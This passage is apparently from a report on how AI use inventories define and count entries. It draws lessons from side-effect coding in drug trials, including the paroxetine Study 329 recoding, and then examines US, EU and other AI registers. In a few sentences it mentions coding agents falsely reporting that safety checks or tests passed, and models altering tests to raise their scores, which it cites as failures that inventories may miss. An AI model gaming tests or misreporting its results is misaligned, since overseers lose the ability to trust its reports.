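Grouping failures by use makes a fault in one version harder to detect than not grouping them. If the fault were in one use, such as screening applications, the results in the two right-hand columns would be reversed. Officials rarely know in advance which kind of fault they will face, so they have reason to count the same failures in more than one way.

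However, more comparisons produce more false alarms. If officials set the alarm at three failures instead of five, they would catch the faulty version in 88% of months instead of 56%. Each healthy entry would reach three failures by chance in 1.4% of months, but with 20 entries, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 25% a month. Sorting the failures again by supplier and by office would produce more false alarms. Analysts can compensate by requiring stronger evidence, but they will then miss more real faults.

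The example also assumes that officials know the normal failure rate, that every failure gets reported and that failures are independent. One bad update can cause several failures at once, so clusters would occur more often than the Poisson distribution predicts. No grouping can reveal a failure that nobody records, such as a coding agent's false report that a safety check passed.

### How drug safety analysts group side effects

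Drug regulators have long had to choose how finely to divide reports of harm. After a drug goes on sale, doctors, patients and manufacturers report suspected side effects to national and international databases. Analysts search these databases for signals, meaning drugs and reactions that appear together more often than expected. One common measure is the proportional reporting ratio:

Proportional reporting ratio = share of the drug's reports that mention the reaction ÷ share of other drugs' reports that mention it

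The ratio depends on what counts as the same reaction. If coders file cases of liver damage from a drug under four names, each name gets only some of the cases, and perhaps none looks unusual.

Most databases code reactions with MedDRA, the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities, which arranges its terms in five levels. Dupuch, Dupuch and colleagues (2014), in *Exploitation of semantic methods to cluster pharmacovigilance terms*, give the size of each level in the 2010 version:

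| MedDRA level | Number of terms | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System organ class | 26 | Musculoskeletal and connective tissue disorders |
| High level group term | 332 | Joint disorders |
| High level term | 1,688 | Arthropathies NEC (joint diseases not elsewhere classified) |
| Preferred term | 18,209 | Arthritis |
| Lowest level term | 66,587 | Knee arthritis |

A coder chooses a term close to the reporter's own words, and an analyst can later count at any higher level. The number of levels reflects two conflicting needs, which *A case report* (Alecu, Bousquet and Jaulent, 2008) describes. Coders need many precise terms to record what happened, while analysts need to group similar conditions because the data for each term are otherwise too sparse to reveal a signal.

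Coders also do not always choose the same term for the same reaction. Marcilly, Douze and colleagues (2020) report in *How to interact with medical terminologies?* that the choice may depend on whether the coder is a doctor or a pharmacist, the coder's experience and how the reporter described the symptoms. Coders could record purpura (bleeding under the skin) as "purpuric rash", "rash hemorrhagic" or several other terms.

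Moving up the levels does not always solve this, because MedDRA sorts mainly by part of the body. An analyst looking for heart attacks would want both "coronary artery embolism", which is under cardiac disorders, and "troponin T increased", a blood test result that suggests heart damage. MedDRA puts the blood test under investigations, a different organ class. The broader group that contains coronary artery embolism also includes chest discomfort, which often has other causes. An analyst who used that group would miss some relevant reports and include irrelevant ones. The list by use had a similar problem in the example of the 1,000 deployments, because its entries did not match the cause of the fault.

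For this reason, experts have compiled groupings called Standardised MedDRA Queries. Each is a list of terms related to one safety topic, wherever they appear in the hierarchy. The query for bleeding covers all parts of the body. The one for angioedema, a swelling beneath the skin, includes terms for immune, skin and eye disorders. In 2010 there were 84 queries, ranging in size from 47 terms for disorders of the white of the eye to 8,036 for cancers. The original codes stay in the database, so analysts can apply a different query to the same reports later. But experts have to compile the lists by hand, and Marcilly and colleagues still found too few of them to meet every need.

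Software can build some groupings if somebody has recorded the right facts about each term. Alecu and colleagues tried this with WHO-ART, another vocabulary for side effects, whose own groups were either very large or very small. Using only links showing that one term is a kind of another, the software found none of the 55 terms in the experts' group for bleeding. When they added links to the body part and the type of damage, it found 46. It also included 20 terms outside the experts' group, so an expert would still need to check the result.

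Dupuch and colleagues write that grouping similar terms may reveal a drug's toxicity more quickly. Their experiments tested only whether software could reproduce experts' queries, and they found that it could generate parts of them.

A more direct test appears in Winnenburg and Shah (2016), in *Generalized enrichment analysis improves the detection of adverse drug events*. They took 105,354 pairs of drugs and possible side effects from the subject headings of medical articles, and grouped the side effects by how specific each term was. To measure this, they calculated a term's information content:

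Information content = −log₂(share of articles indexed with the term or a narrower one)

Rare terms score high. "Aneurysm, ruptured" scores 10.65, or about one article in 1,600, and "vascular diseases" scores 4.03, or about one in 16. The program replaced terms that were too specific with broader ones whose scores fell within a chosen range. This works better than cutting the hierarchy at a fixed level, because terms on the same level can differ greatly in specificity, as "tennis elbow" and "bone diseases" do.

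Winnenburg and Shah checked the results against a list of known links between 174 drugs and four kinds of harm. Their best method found 71% of the real links, and 92% of the links it flagged were real. The best method based on the proportional reporting ratio scored 69% on both measures. But Winnenburg and Shah's method also used a different statistical test, which corrected for side effects that tend to appear together, so grouping may account for only part of the gain. They used published articles instead of case reports, and measured accuracy, not how early a signal appeared.

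Their experience suggests that analysts can group too much or too little. Terms that scored below 3 tended to be too general to be useful, and those that scored above 10 tended to be too specific. The best range depends on the task, and researchers have to find it by trial and error.

### Suicidal behavior coded as "emotional lability"

In the 1990s the drug company SmithKline Beecham, now GSK, tested the antidepressant paroxetine (Paxil) in many trials. Investigators recorded side effects in their own words, and the company converted these into standard terms from its own coding dictionary. It coded many suicidal thoughts and acts as "emotional lability", which ordinarily means rapid changes of mood.

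Case records in GSK's *Appendix VII*, which covers trials for conditions other than depression, give both the investigator's wording and the coded terms. An investigator wrote "suicide attempt" for a 51-year-old woman on paroxetine who needed hospital treatment, and coders recorded it as depression and emotional lability. Coders also used emotional lability for a suicide attempt by a woman on placebo, so they did not reserve the term for patients on the drug. A reader who saw only the coded terms would have had no reason to suspect a suicide attempt in either case.

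By 2003 regulators were concerned that antidepressants might make some young people suicidal. The British regulator advised against giving paroxetine to anyone under 18. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also issued warnings. It found that companies had coded suicidal events inconsistently across trials, so it asked experts at Columbia University to reclassify them (Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry, 2020, *Duty to Warn*).

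*Columbia Classification Algorithm of Suicide Assessment (C-CASA)*, by Posner, Oquendo and colleagues, describes how they did this. Drug companies identified 427 adverse events from 25 trials in children and adolescents. Three of nine independent experts, chosen at random, evaluated each event using written accounts of what had happened instead of the companies' codes. They did not know whether the patient had taken the drug or a placebo, so their expectations about the drug could not influence how they classified borderline cases. According to the National Academies' *CNS Clinical Trials* (2010), the FDA then counted four categories as suicidality: completed suicide, attempted suicide, preparation for imminent suicidal behavior and suicidal thoughts.

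Spielmans and colleagues reported that, across 23 trials, the odds of suicidality (the number of patients who had an event divided by the number who did not) were 71% higher on antidepressants than on placebo (odds ratio 1.71, 95% confidence interval 1.14 to 2.77). The FDA team's analysis, published in 2006, found an overall relative risk of 1.95, according to MDedge's *Antidepressants raise suicide risk data show*. In a briefing document, FDA (2006) called the results, from 24 trials with more than 4,400 patients, the first systematic demonstration that antidepressants can cause suicidality.

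In the recoding, as in bridge coding, experts applied a new scheme to old records. But here the FDA was mainly interested in the difference between drug and placebo, which analysts could measure reliably only after suicidal events had their own consistent category.

The choice of measurement also mattered. Spielmans and colleagues describe GSK's own review of its trials of paroxetine in young people. The reviewers, who also did not know who had taken the drug, found suicide-related events in 3.4% of patients on paroxetine and 0.9% of those on placebo. But the suicide questions on the trials' depression questionnaires showed no difference between the two groups.

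### The reanalysis of Study 329

One of these trials, Study 329, compared paroxetine with an older antidepressant, imipramine, and a placebo in 275 adolescents with depression. In 2001 Keller and colleagues reported that paroxetine was safe and effective in the trial. Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues (2015), in *Restoring Study 329*, reanalysed the data and concluded that paroxetine was neither. They translated the investigators' original descriptions of adverse events into MedDRA terms without knowing which treatment each patient had received.

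| Patients with suicidal or self-injurious behavior | Paroxetine (93 patients) | Imipramine (95) | Placebo (87) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keller and colleagues' article | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| The company's full report | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Le Noury and colleagues | 11 | 4 | 2 |

Recoding explains only part of the increase. Le Noury and colleagues also counted events that occurred while patients were tapering off the drugs, most of which the company had assigned to a later phase of the study. They acknowledge that other coders might get different figures, and they classify one imipramine case and one placebo case as only possible. But the FDA's recoding had also found more cases on paroxetine than the original article did, eight instead of five.

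The reanalysis has other limitations. The team could view the patients' case forms only one page at a time, through a remote computer system, and checked 93 of the 275. Le Noury and colleagues disclose that two of the researchers had worked for people suing drug companies, including over paroxetine. GSK maintains that the original article reflected its authors' honest views and was not misleading.

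Suicidal behavior was not the only harm that the original categories made harder to see. Keller and colleagues had no category for psychiatric side effects, and instead placed them under "nervous system" with headaches and dizziness. Le Noury and colleagues' figures allow a reader to separate these again:

| Events in the original "nervous system" group | Paroxetine | Placebo | Paroxetine rate ÷ placebo rate |
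|---|---|---|---|
| All events | 115 | 65 | 1.7 |
| Headache and dizziness | 54 | 50 | 1.0 |
| Everything else | 61 | 15 | 3.8 |

Headache and dizziness were about equally common on paroxetine and placebo. Including them reduced the difference between the groups from nearly fourfold to less than twofold, as the dilution formula predicts. When Le Noury and colleagues gave psychiatric events their own category, they counted 103 on paroxetine and 24 on placebo.

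Splitting one side effect among several terms could hide harms in the same article, because Keller and colleagues listed only side effects that affected at least 5% of patients. Le Noury and colleagues point out that coders could record agitation as agitation, anxiety, nervousness, hyperkinesis (excessive movement) or emotional lability. If 12 of the 93 patients on paroxetine became agitated, that would be 13%, enough to be listed. But if coders divided those patients equally among four of these terms, each term would have three patients, or about 3%, and none would be listed.

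A code can also assign an event to the wrong body system. The company's dictionary coded "sore throat" as "pharyngitis", an inflammation classed as a respiratory problem. In people taking drugs like paroxetine, a sore throat can come from abnormal muscle contractions, which are a neurological side effect. MedDRA keeps the term "sore throat", so an analyst can still consider both explanations.

Labels about cause created a further difficulty. Eleven patients on paroxetine had adverse events that investigators considered serious, compared with two on placebo, but the investigators attributed the events to the drug in only one of the 11. An investigator assessing a single patient can easily blame the illness or something else, and the difference becomes clear only when someone compares the two groups. Reviewers of AI incidents who decide case by case whether the system was at fault could miss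 a pattern in the same way.

Le Noury and colleagues found 159 adverse events in the 31 paroxetine case forms they checked, but the company's listing had only 136 for the same patients. The other 23 were missing from the company's coded tables, so regrouping the listing could not have recovered them.

Zarin and Tse (2016), in *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD) within the Context of the Trial Reporting*, agree that researchers needed the original case forms to find the misclassified events. They argue that public registration of trials and their results could have exposed many of Study 329's other problems. But many proposals for sharing trial data would release only coded data, and researchers who saw the code "emotional lability" without the investigator's own words could not have corrected it.

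### Sorting patients by the wrong treatment

The choice of what to sort by can weaken a signal even when the events are well classified, as a later publication on another trial shows. The Treatment for Adolescents with Depression Study, a publicly funded US trial, compared the antidepressant fluoxetine with placebo, talking therapy, and fluoxetine plus therapy. Its researchers used the Columbia scheme.

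During the first 12 weeks, 10 of 109 patients on fluoxetine had suicidal events, compared with 3 of 112 on placebo, a statistically significant difference. After that, patients learned which treatment they had received, and several in the placebo group switched to fluoxetine or therapy. A later paper covered all 36 weeks but still grouped patients by the treatment they had started with. Over that period, 16 patients in the fluoxetine group and 12 in the placebo group had suicidal events, and the difference was no longer significant.

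Spielmans and colleagues found that nine of those 12 placebo patients were taking an antidepressant when the event happened. Researchers often sort patients by their original treatment to keep the groups comparable, but here it meant that many events on antidepressants counted towards placebo. The paper did report, in a note under a table, that the risk was higher on fluoxetine when the researchers counted only events during the assigned treatment.

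An AI inventory could produce the same error if a supplier replaced the model in a product and the office didn't update its records. The office would then record the new model's failures under the old one.

### Objections to the warning

In October 2004 the FDA required a prominent warning on antidepressants about suicidal thoughts and behavior in young people. Critics argued that the warning would cause more suicides than it prevented, because doctors would prescribe fewer antidepressants and leave depression untreated. The Pink Sheet's *Antidepressant pediatric risk re-examined* (2007) reported that they pointed to a 14% rise in the suicide rate among young Americans between 2003 and 2004, the largest annual rise since 1979. The article also cited a study that found the benefits of antidepressants for young people outweighed the risk.

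Psychiatric Times' *Reexamining link between antidepressants and suicidality children and adolescents* pointed out that nobody in the trials died by suicide and that there were very few suicidal events. Combining suicidal thoughts with suicide attempts gave the FDA enough events to detect a difference but made the result harder to interpret, since most people who think about suicide do not attempt it. According to PsychiatryOnline, the FDA's researchers found the increase consistent across trials but said its implications for treatment were less clear.

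Spielmans and colleagues defend the warning. They point out that it came too late in 2004 to explain that whole year's rise in suicides, and that the rate hardly changed in 2005, although the critics had predicted a further increase. The timing does not fully settle the matter, because the FDA's public warnings in 2003 could have affected prescribing before the formal one. Another study reported more suicide attempts after the warning, but it used psychiatric drug poisonings as a proxy for attempts, and in earlier US data about a third of such poisonings were not suicide attempts.

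More recent trials have been less consistent. In three that used a questionnaire designed to detect suicidality, rates were similar on drug and placebo. Spielmans and colleagues dispute one of these because its placebo count included events that occurred after patients had left the trial and begun taking the drug.

The recoding is good evidence that antidepressants increased suicidal thoughts and behavior in the earlier trials, because the companies had assigned treatments at random and the experts did not know who had taken the drug. It cannot show whether the warning saved lives, which also depends on how many young people went without treatment and what happened to them.

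## What do current AI inventories count as one entry, and what do they leave out?

The experts who recoded the antidepressant trials had written accounts of the suicidal events and knew that each had happened to one patient. Analysts of AI inventories have less information. In the US federal inventory, one entry may cover a tool that a few researchers are trying out, while another covers a chatbot that thousands of employees use. The inventory also has no field for the model that a tool runs on.

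### What the US government counts as a use

OMB defines a use case as a specific scenario but does not explain how specific the scenario has to be. If a veterans' hospital summarises patient notes with the same program in three departments, one official might reasonably report one use and another three. OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) uses the same definition.

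Agencies must report an AI use whether it stands alone or is part of other software, and whether they built or bought it. They must also report uses that have not started yet and uses that ended in the past year, so the 3,611 entries for 2025 include more than the AI tools in regular use. An entry's stage can be pre-deployment, pilot, deployed or retired. Nearly 60% of the entries that give a stage are in pre-deployment or pilot, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). Roughly 9% of all entries are retired, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

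The exclusions for defense, intelligence and national security keep some of the most sensitive uses out of the count. In 2024 OMB asked for aggregate figures on Defense Department uses, but it left that request out of its 2025 instructions. Brookings notes that the inventory also omits AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting body the Trump administration set up in 2025. Under the 2024 guidance, software that follows only rules written by people did not count as AI, however much it affected the public.

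Agencies can also report a use to OMB but withhold it from the public when disclosure law allows. OMB does not let them withhold a use to avoid embarrassment or to hide inefficiency or lawbreaking.

The twenty common uses that an agency may report only once include booking travel, sorting email, searching agency documents and unlocking phones with face recognition. Most are routine office tasks, but the list also includes generating code and managing security controls for information systems. A coding tool can introduce a flaw into software that many people depend on, and a security tool may have wide access to an agency's network. METR also recorded models altering tests to raise their scores on programming tasks, so this kind of failure could occur in a use that has no separate entry in the inventory.

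Unless one of these uses is high-impact, an agency only has to certify that it has the use somewhere. Some agencies publish more. The Department of Energy's *DOE AI Use Case Inventory* has a second spreadsheet for the merged uses, with an estimated number of software licences for each category, so readers can at least tell a common tool from a rare one.

The consolidated list was new in 2025. The Federal Reserve's *AI Use Case Inventory* (2026), for example, lists individual and consolidated uses separately for 2025 but only individual uses for 2024. An agency that gave its meeting transcription tool a row in 2024 could move it to the consolidated list a year later. Its main inventory would then have one fewer row, even though staff still used the tool.

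### What the fields record

OMB's 2025 instructions list 23 general fields and nine more for deployed high-impact uses. The table compares these fields with what someone investigating a failure might want to know.

| Question | Field in the 2025 inventory |
|---|---|
| Which office has the AI? | Agency and bureau (one entry can cover several bureaus) |
| What does it do? | Name, topic, type of AI, problem, benefits and outputs |
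| Who supplied it? | Whether the agency bought or built it, and the vendor's name |
| Which system does it belong to? | System name, if the system has a security authorization |
| What data went into it? | Description of the data for training, fine-tuning or evaluating "the model(s)" |
| When did it start? | One date |
| Which model does it run on? | None |
| Which version, and when did that last change? | None |
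| How many people use it? | None |
| Can it act without a person's approval? | None |

The field about data refers to "the model(s) used in this use case", so OMB evidently expected that a use might depend on several models. But the inventory has no field where agencies can name them.

Agencies can name a model in a free-text field, and some do. According to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*, 102 uses run on some version of Microsoft's Copilot, and Anthropic's Claude is mentioned 25 times. Copilot is a product name and does not identify the underlying model.

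The missing field mattered in practice in 2026, when the Trump administration ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's software after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. Someone looking for the affected uses in the public inventory could search for "Claude" and find those 25 mentions. They would miss any supplier's product that runs on Claude if its entry names only the supplier. Agencies may have better internal records, but the public cannot check.

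According to FedScoop's *Trump White House issues internal federal guidance on AI reporting*, OMB added the vendor's name to the inventory between 2024 and 2025 but dropped the contract number, which had shown how agencies were buying AI. It also replaced the separate dates for each phase with a single date and stopped asking whether a high-impact tool can act without human intervention. That question would have helped readers identify agents.

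The 2024 form also had a question, dropped from the 2025 form, about how a project reused existing tools, libraries and AI infrastructure. The answers could have shown that two entries shared a component, but they would not have provided a model lineage, which is a record of the base model, version and further training behind a system.

A shorter form is easier to complete, and agencies already leave many fields blank. Brookings found that only about 1,600 of the 3,611 entries give any detail about whether contractors or agency staff developed the AI. If OMB added a field for the model, many agencies might leave that blank too, especially if their suppliers had not told them which model they used.

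### NASA's rise from 18 entries to 425

NASA reported 18 uses of AI in 2024 and 425 in 2025. After changes in the reporting requirements and feedback on its 2024 submission, it had begun to include research and development projects that it had not reported before. Its spokeswoman, Jennifer Dooren, told FedScoop that no major change in strategy or actual use had caused the increase.

OMB's instructions support this explanation. In 2024 OMB exempted research and development from the inventory unless the AI already influenced decisions about individuals or was covered by an approved agreement to transfer it into agency operations. In 2025 it exempted only basic and applied research, and required agencies to list research intended to produce a particular AI application for their own use. A tool that a NASA team was building for the agency could therefore have been exempt in 2024 but not in 2025.

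If NASA's use of AI did not change, its comparability ratio would be 425 ÷ 18, or about 24, compared with 1.58 for Alzheimer's disease.

The Energy Department also had trouble with this boundary. It attributed a rise in its 2023 inventory to clearer rules on what counted as research and development. Its total fell the following year, then rose 330% to 340 entries in 2025.

NASA added enough new entries to affect figures for the whole government. These entries made science the most common topic in 2025, although agencies left the topic blank for many entries and the list of topics had changed since 2024. They also lowered the share of uses marked high-impact. Agencies marked 445 of the 3,611 entries as high-impact (12.3%), including only one from NASA. Without NASA, the share would be 444 of 3,186 (13.9%). A reader could mistake the lower share for a sign that federal AI had become less risky.

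### Two growth rates for the same year

Government Executive reported that the number of federal AI uses grew by 105% in 2025, and ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* also reported that it had more than doubled. Brookings and FedScoop put the growth at about 70%. All four used the same 2025 total but compared it with different 2024 totals.

Agencies had to submit their 2024 inventories by December 16, 2024. A day later, OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2024) listed 1,757 uses from 37 agencies. Several agencies had missed the deadline, and OMB added their entries as they came in. By the middle of 2025, the list had grown to 2,133 uses, according to FedScoop.

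| Comparison | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 2024 list | 1,757 | 3,611 | 106% |
| Updated 2024 list | 2,133 | 3,611 | 69% |
| Updated 2024 list, without NASA | 2,115 | 3,186 | 51% |

(The first figure is 105.5% before rounding, which Government Executive gives as 105%.)

The updated list is the better baseline because OMB published the combined 2025 inventory in April 2026, months after agencies had filed, so late entries had time to arrive in both years. Leaving out NASA removes the clearest effect of the new reporting rules. Other agencies may have gained entries for the same reason, or lost some to the merged list, so even 51% is a rough estimate of how much AI use grew. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings told FedScoop that the increase probably came from both better reporting and new uses, as well as from NASA.

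Even the number of agencies varies between sources. Government Executive counts 56 that submitted inventories in 2025, while Brookings counts 41 that documented uses. The higher figure may include agencies that reported having no AI.

### How the Justice Department merged its entries

Agencies merged entries before OMB created its list of common uses. The Department of Justice, for example, merged entries under two different rules in its *AI Inventory* for 2024. The inventory has 241 entries, about sixteen times as many as in 2023, from the department's 42 components, such as the FBI.

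Under its first rule, the department clustered entries only if several components used the same commercial tool for the same purpose and for nothing else. Readers of a clustered entry can still tell which product was used and for what task. A fault in the tool is likely to affect every component under the entry, so merging should make the fault easier to detect.

The department was much less strict with its eLitigation tools, which lawyers use to handle evidence and documents in court cases. It reported these tools together even though their AI features, purposes and contexts vary. The department acknowledges that people's rights are at stake in this work, and that the details of each use may determine whether it counts as rights-impacting. A single label for the group cannot reflect those differences. A fault in one product could also go unnoticed among the others, as a faulty model version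 did in the pooled list of 1,000 deployments.

Grouping them was practical for the department, which was preparing a single policy for all eLitigation uses. But a group that works for writing policy can still be too broad for tracing a fault.

OMB's later rule for common uses resembles the second approach, because agencies merge entries by task, regardless of product. An agency with three coding assistants from three suppliers can report "generating code" once, whereas the Justice Department's strict rule would have required three entries.

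### Following an entry from one year to the next

An analyst who wants to know whether a use has changed must first find it in both years' inventories. OMB requires each entry to have an identifier and forbids agencies to reassign a retired use's identifier. But it lets them delete the identifiers from the copies they publish. Brookings found that some entries have no identifier, and that OMB's combined lists for 2023 and 2024 left them out.

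Brookings therefore matched entries by agency and name. It found just over 1,000 that appeared in both 2024 and 2025, or about half of the updated 2024 list. More should have matched, because agencies must keep a retired use on the list for one more year. The names alone do not show whether agencies renamed the unmatched entries, split them, moved them to the merged list or removed them because they no longer met the criteria.

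The Justice Department's 2024 inventory is missing an entry related to face recognition, FedScoop reports. The 2023 inventory had included the FBI's use of Rekognition, Amazon's image-recognition software. OMB had told agencies to mark retired uses instead of deleting them, but the department also withheld some information on law enforcement in 2024. The FBI may have stopped using the software, or the department may have withheld the entry or put it under another name. These possibilities have different implications for someone worried about face recognition, and the inventory does not show which is correct.

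Researchers who combine several lists face the same difficulty within a single year. A team at George Mason University (2026) collected federal AI uses from OMB's list, 22 departmental inventories, government websites and news articles, then used software to match records of the same use by comparing the wording and meaning of their descriptions. This method could count similar projects at two offices as one use, or count one project as two if its descriptions were very different.

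Some of these problems come from carelessness rather than the rules. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, reviewed 23 civilian agencies' inventories and recommended that 15 of the agencies add missing information and bring their data into line with OMB's guidance. Inventories have improved since, but they still depend on what each agency chooses to report.

### The EU database

The EU's AI Act requires a public database of high-risk AI systems, those used for sensitive purposes such as hiring, education or policing. Each entry covers one AI system as its provider puts it on the market. The provider is the company or authority that developed the system, or had it developed, and offers it under its own name.

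Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the amended Act, lists the fields a provider fills in. These include the system's trade name, any further reference needed to identify and trace it, its intended purpose, a short description of its data and operating logic, its status, and the countries where it is available. As in the US inventory, there is no separate field for the model. A provider could name the model when describing the operating logic but does not have to.

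The database does preserve some information that merging loses in the US. Public authorities that use a high-risk system file their own entries, each linked to the provider's entry. A reader can therefore see when several authorities depend on the same product, and can count either products or authorities.

The Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, to systems used solely for scientific research, or to research and testing before a system goes on sale. It does cover tests in real-world conditions, and providers must register those tests separately when the system is high-risk. An ordinary office chatbot would not normally need an entry.

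A system can also be missing from the database because of its age. If a system is already on the market when the high-risk rules take effect, they apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. One of two near-identical hiring tools could therefore be left out because it went on sale a month before the other. Systems intended for public authorities are not permanently exempt, but their providers and users have until August 2030 to comply.

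Lawmakers disagreed in 2025 and 2026 over whether providers should have to register another group of systems, those that serve a sensitive purpose but that their providers judge not to be high-risk. A provider can make this judgment if, for example, the system performs only a narrow procedural task. The European Commission proposed dropping the registration requirement for these systems. Parliament and the member states' governments restored it, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

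The European Union's final law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), keeps these systems in the database but removes two fields: the countries where a system is available and the summary of why the provider considers it not high-risk. The provider must still state which legal condition it relies on and keep a record of its assessment, which national authorities can request. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), the purpose was to streamline compliance and reduce costs.

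Under the Commission's proposal, readers could not have told a system that its provider had judged not high-risk apart from one that did not exist. They will now be able to count such systems and see which condition each provider used, but not the provider's reasoning. There is little evidence yet on how well this works, because the high-risk rules for these purposes do not apply until December 2, 2027.

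Some high-risk systems need approval from an outside assessment body, and the same law introduces codes for the kinds of AI that each body is qualified to assess. Generative AI has its own code, while agentic AI shares one with all "other emerging AI technologies not covered by other codes". The designers of the ICD avoided this kind of top-level "other" category. The codes also do not specify how to classify an agent that runs on a generative model, as most current agents do. They apply to assessment bodies, not to entries in the database, so they will not directly affect its counts.

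### Other registers

Governments and companies elsewhere define an entry differently. Canada launched a register of AI uses in 2025 that is similar to the US inventory, according to Schneier's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning*. The table compares the US and EU schemes with five others and gives the rules of those five as they stood in 2025.

| Inventory | One entry | Main exclusions | Field for the model? |
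|---|---|---|---|
| US federal inventory | A use | Defense, intelligence and national security; most basic and applied research | No |
| EU database | An AI system on the market | Military and national security; research; most systems without a sensitive purpose | No |
| UK algorithmic transparency records | An algorithmic tool | Tools that neither influence decisions about the public nor deal with it directly; sensitive information | Yes, with its version |
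| Dutch Algorithm Register | An algorithm, including simple rule-based ones | Algorithms that authorities do not publish, such as some for investigations | No, but the technical description may name it |
| China's algorithm filings | An algorithm in an online service | Services with little capacity to influence public opinion; internal tools | Yes, in a separate list for generative AI |
| US bank model inventories | A quantitative model | Tools that do not meet the regulators' definition of a model | Yes, because the model is the entry |
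| Company registers of AI agents | An agent | Agents that the company does not know about | Depends on the product |

Totals from these schemes are not comparable. The Dutch register could list a fixed formula that a benefits office uses to calculate payments, while the US inventory would leave it out because it does not count as AI. The Dutch total could therefore be larger even if Dutch authorities had less AI.

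The UK records come closest to what someone would need to trace a faulty model, because they have fields for the model's name and version. But they cover only tools that affect the public, so a coding assistant that civil servants use internally would usually have no record.

China keeps several lists. Companies file recommendation algorithms with the internet regulator, along with the product each one serves. Another list covers public-facing generative AI services and names the model. A company that builds an app on a registered model must also show users the model's name and registration number. An investigator could use this information to link uses to models, but would have to collect it from each app.

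Banks have kept model inventories for much longer than governments have listed AI. In banking, a model is a method that turns data into numerical estimates, such as a formula that predicts whether a borrower will repay. In 2011, US regulators told banks to list any variation of a model separately if it needed its own validation, and to cross-reference it with the other variations. An analyst can then count the variations individually or as a family. A language model that drafts letters to customers might not qualify for the inventory, because it produces text rather than numerical estimates.

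Agent registers are the newest type of AI inventory. Microsoft announced one in November 2025 as part of Agent 365, a product for managing a company's agents. Such a register can help administrators see which agents exist and what each can access, but it might not show when many of them run on the same model.

### Why the count depends on the scheme

The total in an AI inventory depends on what counts as one entry. The invented housing office has three entries if the inventory counts uses, two if it counts products and one if it counts models, even though the office's AI is the same each time. By contrast, when Anderson and colleagues recoded US deaths under ICD-10, deaths moved from one cause to another, but the total could not change because each person still counted once.

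What counts as one entry affects failure rates as well as totals. Suppose 40 offices of an agency use the same coding assistant, and in four of them it falsely reports that its code passed a test. If each office has its own entry, 10% of the entries have had a failure. If the product has one entry, the failure rate is 100%. If the agency reports the assistant only as a common use, no rate can be calculated because there is no individual entry.

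Medicine has some of these difficulties too, since one patient may have several hospital stays or diagnoses, and an analyst has to decide which to count. But King and Bearman could tell that California's new autism diagnoses were mostly added to earlier ones because each client had a continuous record. AI inventories have no equivalent record unless somebody assigns an identifier and keeps it.

Uses of general-purpose tools are especially hard to count. More than three quarters of the largest federal agencies reported giving a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees, according to a White House official quoted by FedScoop. Each employee may find new tasks for it. An agency could report one use, a use for each kind of task, or nothing beyond its merged list, and OMB's definition does not clearly rule out any of these.

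Systems also share parts. The CIO Council's *AI in Action*, a summary of the federal inventory, reports that over 35% of the AI in operation runs on an agency's existing data platforms or reuses code or data from another use case. Two entries that share most of their code could be counted as two systems or as one system with two purposes.

Counting each model as one entry helps trace faults that arise in training, because a trained model is a large set of numbers and a technician can check whether two copies are identical. But the same numbers can behave very differently with different instructions, data and tools. For example, an agent might be able to cancel a contract even if it is built on a model that can only draft letters by itself. An inventory meant to identify systems that could take harmful actions therefore needs separate entries for the model and the agent. Customers also often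 use a model through a supplier's service and have no copy to check.

Whoever keeps an inventory must also decide when a changed system becomes a new one. Under the EU's AI Act, a change counts as a "substantial modification" only if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. A provider that had planned in that assessment to replace the underlying model could therefore do so without a substantial modification. The same entry might then cover a system that behaves differently while its trade name and purpose stay the same.

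A company's agents can change faster than an annual inventory can record. One agent may start several others to share a task and shut them down a few minutes later. A company could report thousands of agents if it counts every one it ran during a day, or ten if it counts only the permanent ones its staff set up.

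## Do organisations change a system's risk label when duties attach to it?

Several US agencies removed the high-impact label from AI uses around April 2026, when the duties attached to it took effect. Others kept the label and documented their safeguards. The public records rarely show whether an agency that dropped a label had corrected a mistake, changed how it used the AI or wanted to avoid the duties. Research on hospital billing gives clearer evidence that organisations change how they classify things when money depends on it.

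Unlike most other facts in an inventory, such as whether an entry's topic is "science" or "administration", a risk label can give an agency new duties. If an agency marks an entry high-impact, the Executive Office of the President's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) requires it to test the AI before deployment, write an impact assessment, monitor for harm, train the operators and keep suitable human oversight. The agency must also offer people an appeal where appropriate and collect feedback from users. Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to do all this or stop using the AI.

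The label therefore affects what people later learn about a system. Suppose two tools have the same fault, but only one is labelled high-impact. Staff test and monitor that tool, so they are more likely to find the fault there. An analyst who compared the known faults might wrongly conclude that the other tool was more reliable.

This works only if agencies carry out the duties. Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 inventory lacked some of the required information about safeguards. Agencies first posted most of these entries before the deadline, so they may since have filled some of the gaps.

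### What counts as a "principal basis"

The 2024 and 2025 memos show a smaller change in the test for the risk label than Brookings describes. According to Brookings, agencies had to flag uses that "control or significantly influence" outcomes in 2024, but only those that are "the principal basis" for them in 2025. However, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) already defined rights-impacting AI as AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on someone, and used similar words for safety-impacting AI.

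In an appendix, OMB listed sensitive purposes, such as predicting crime, diagnosing patients and detecting cheating by students. It presumed that AI used to "control or significantly influence" one of these activities affected rights or safety. The 2025 memo has a similar list, but the presumption applies only if the AI is a principal basis for the decision.

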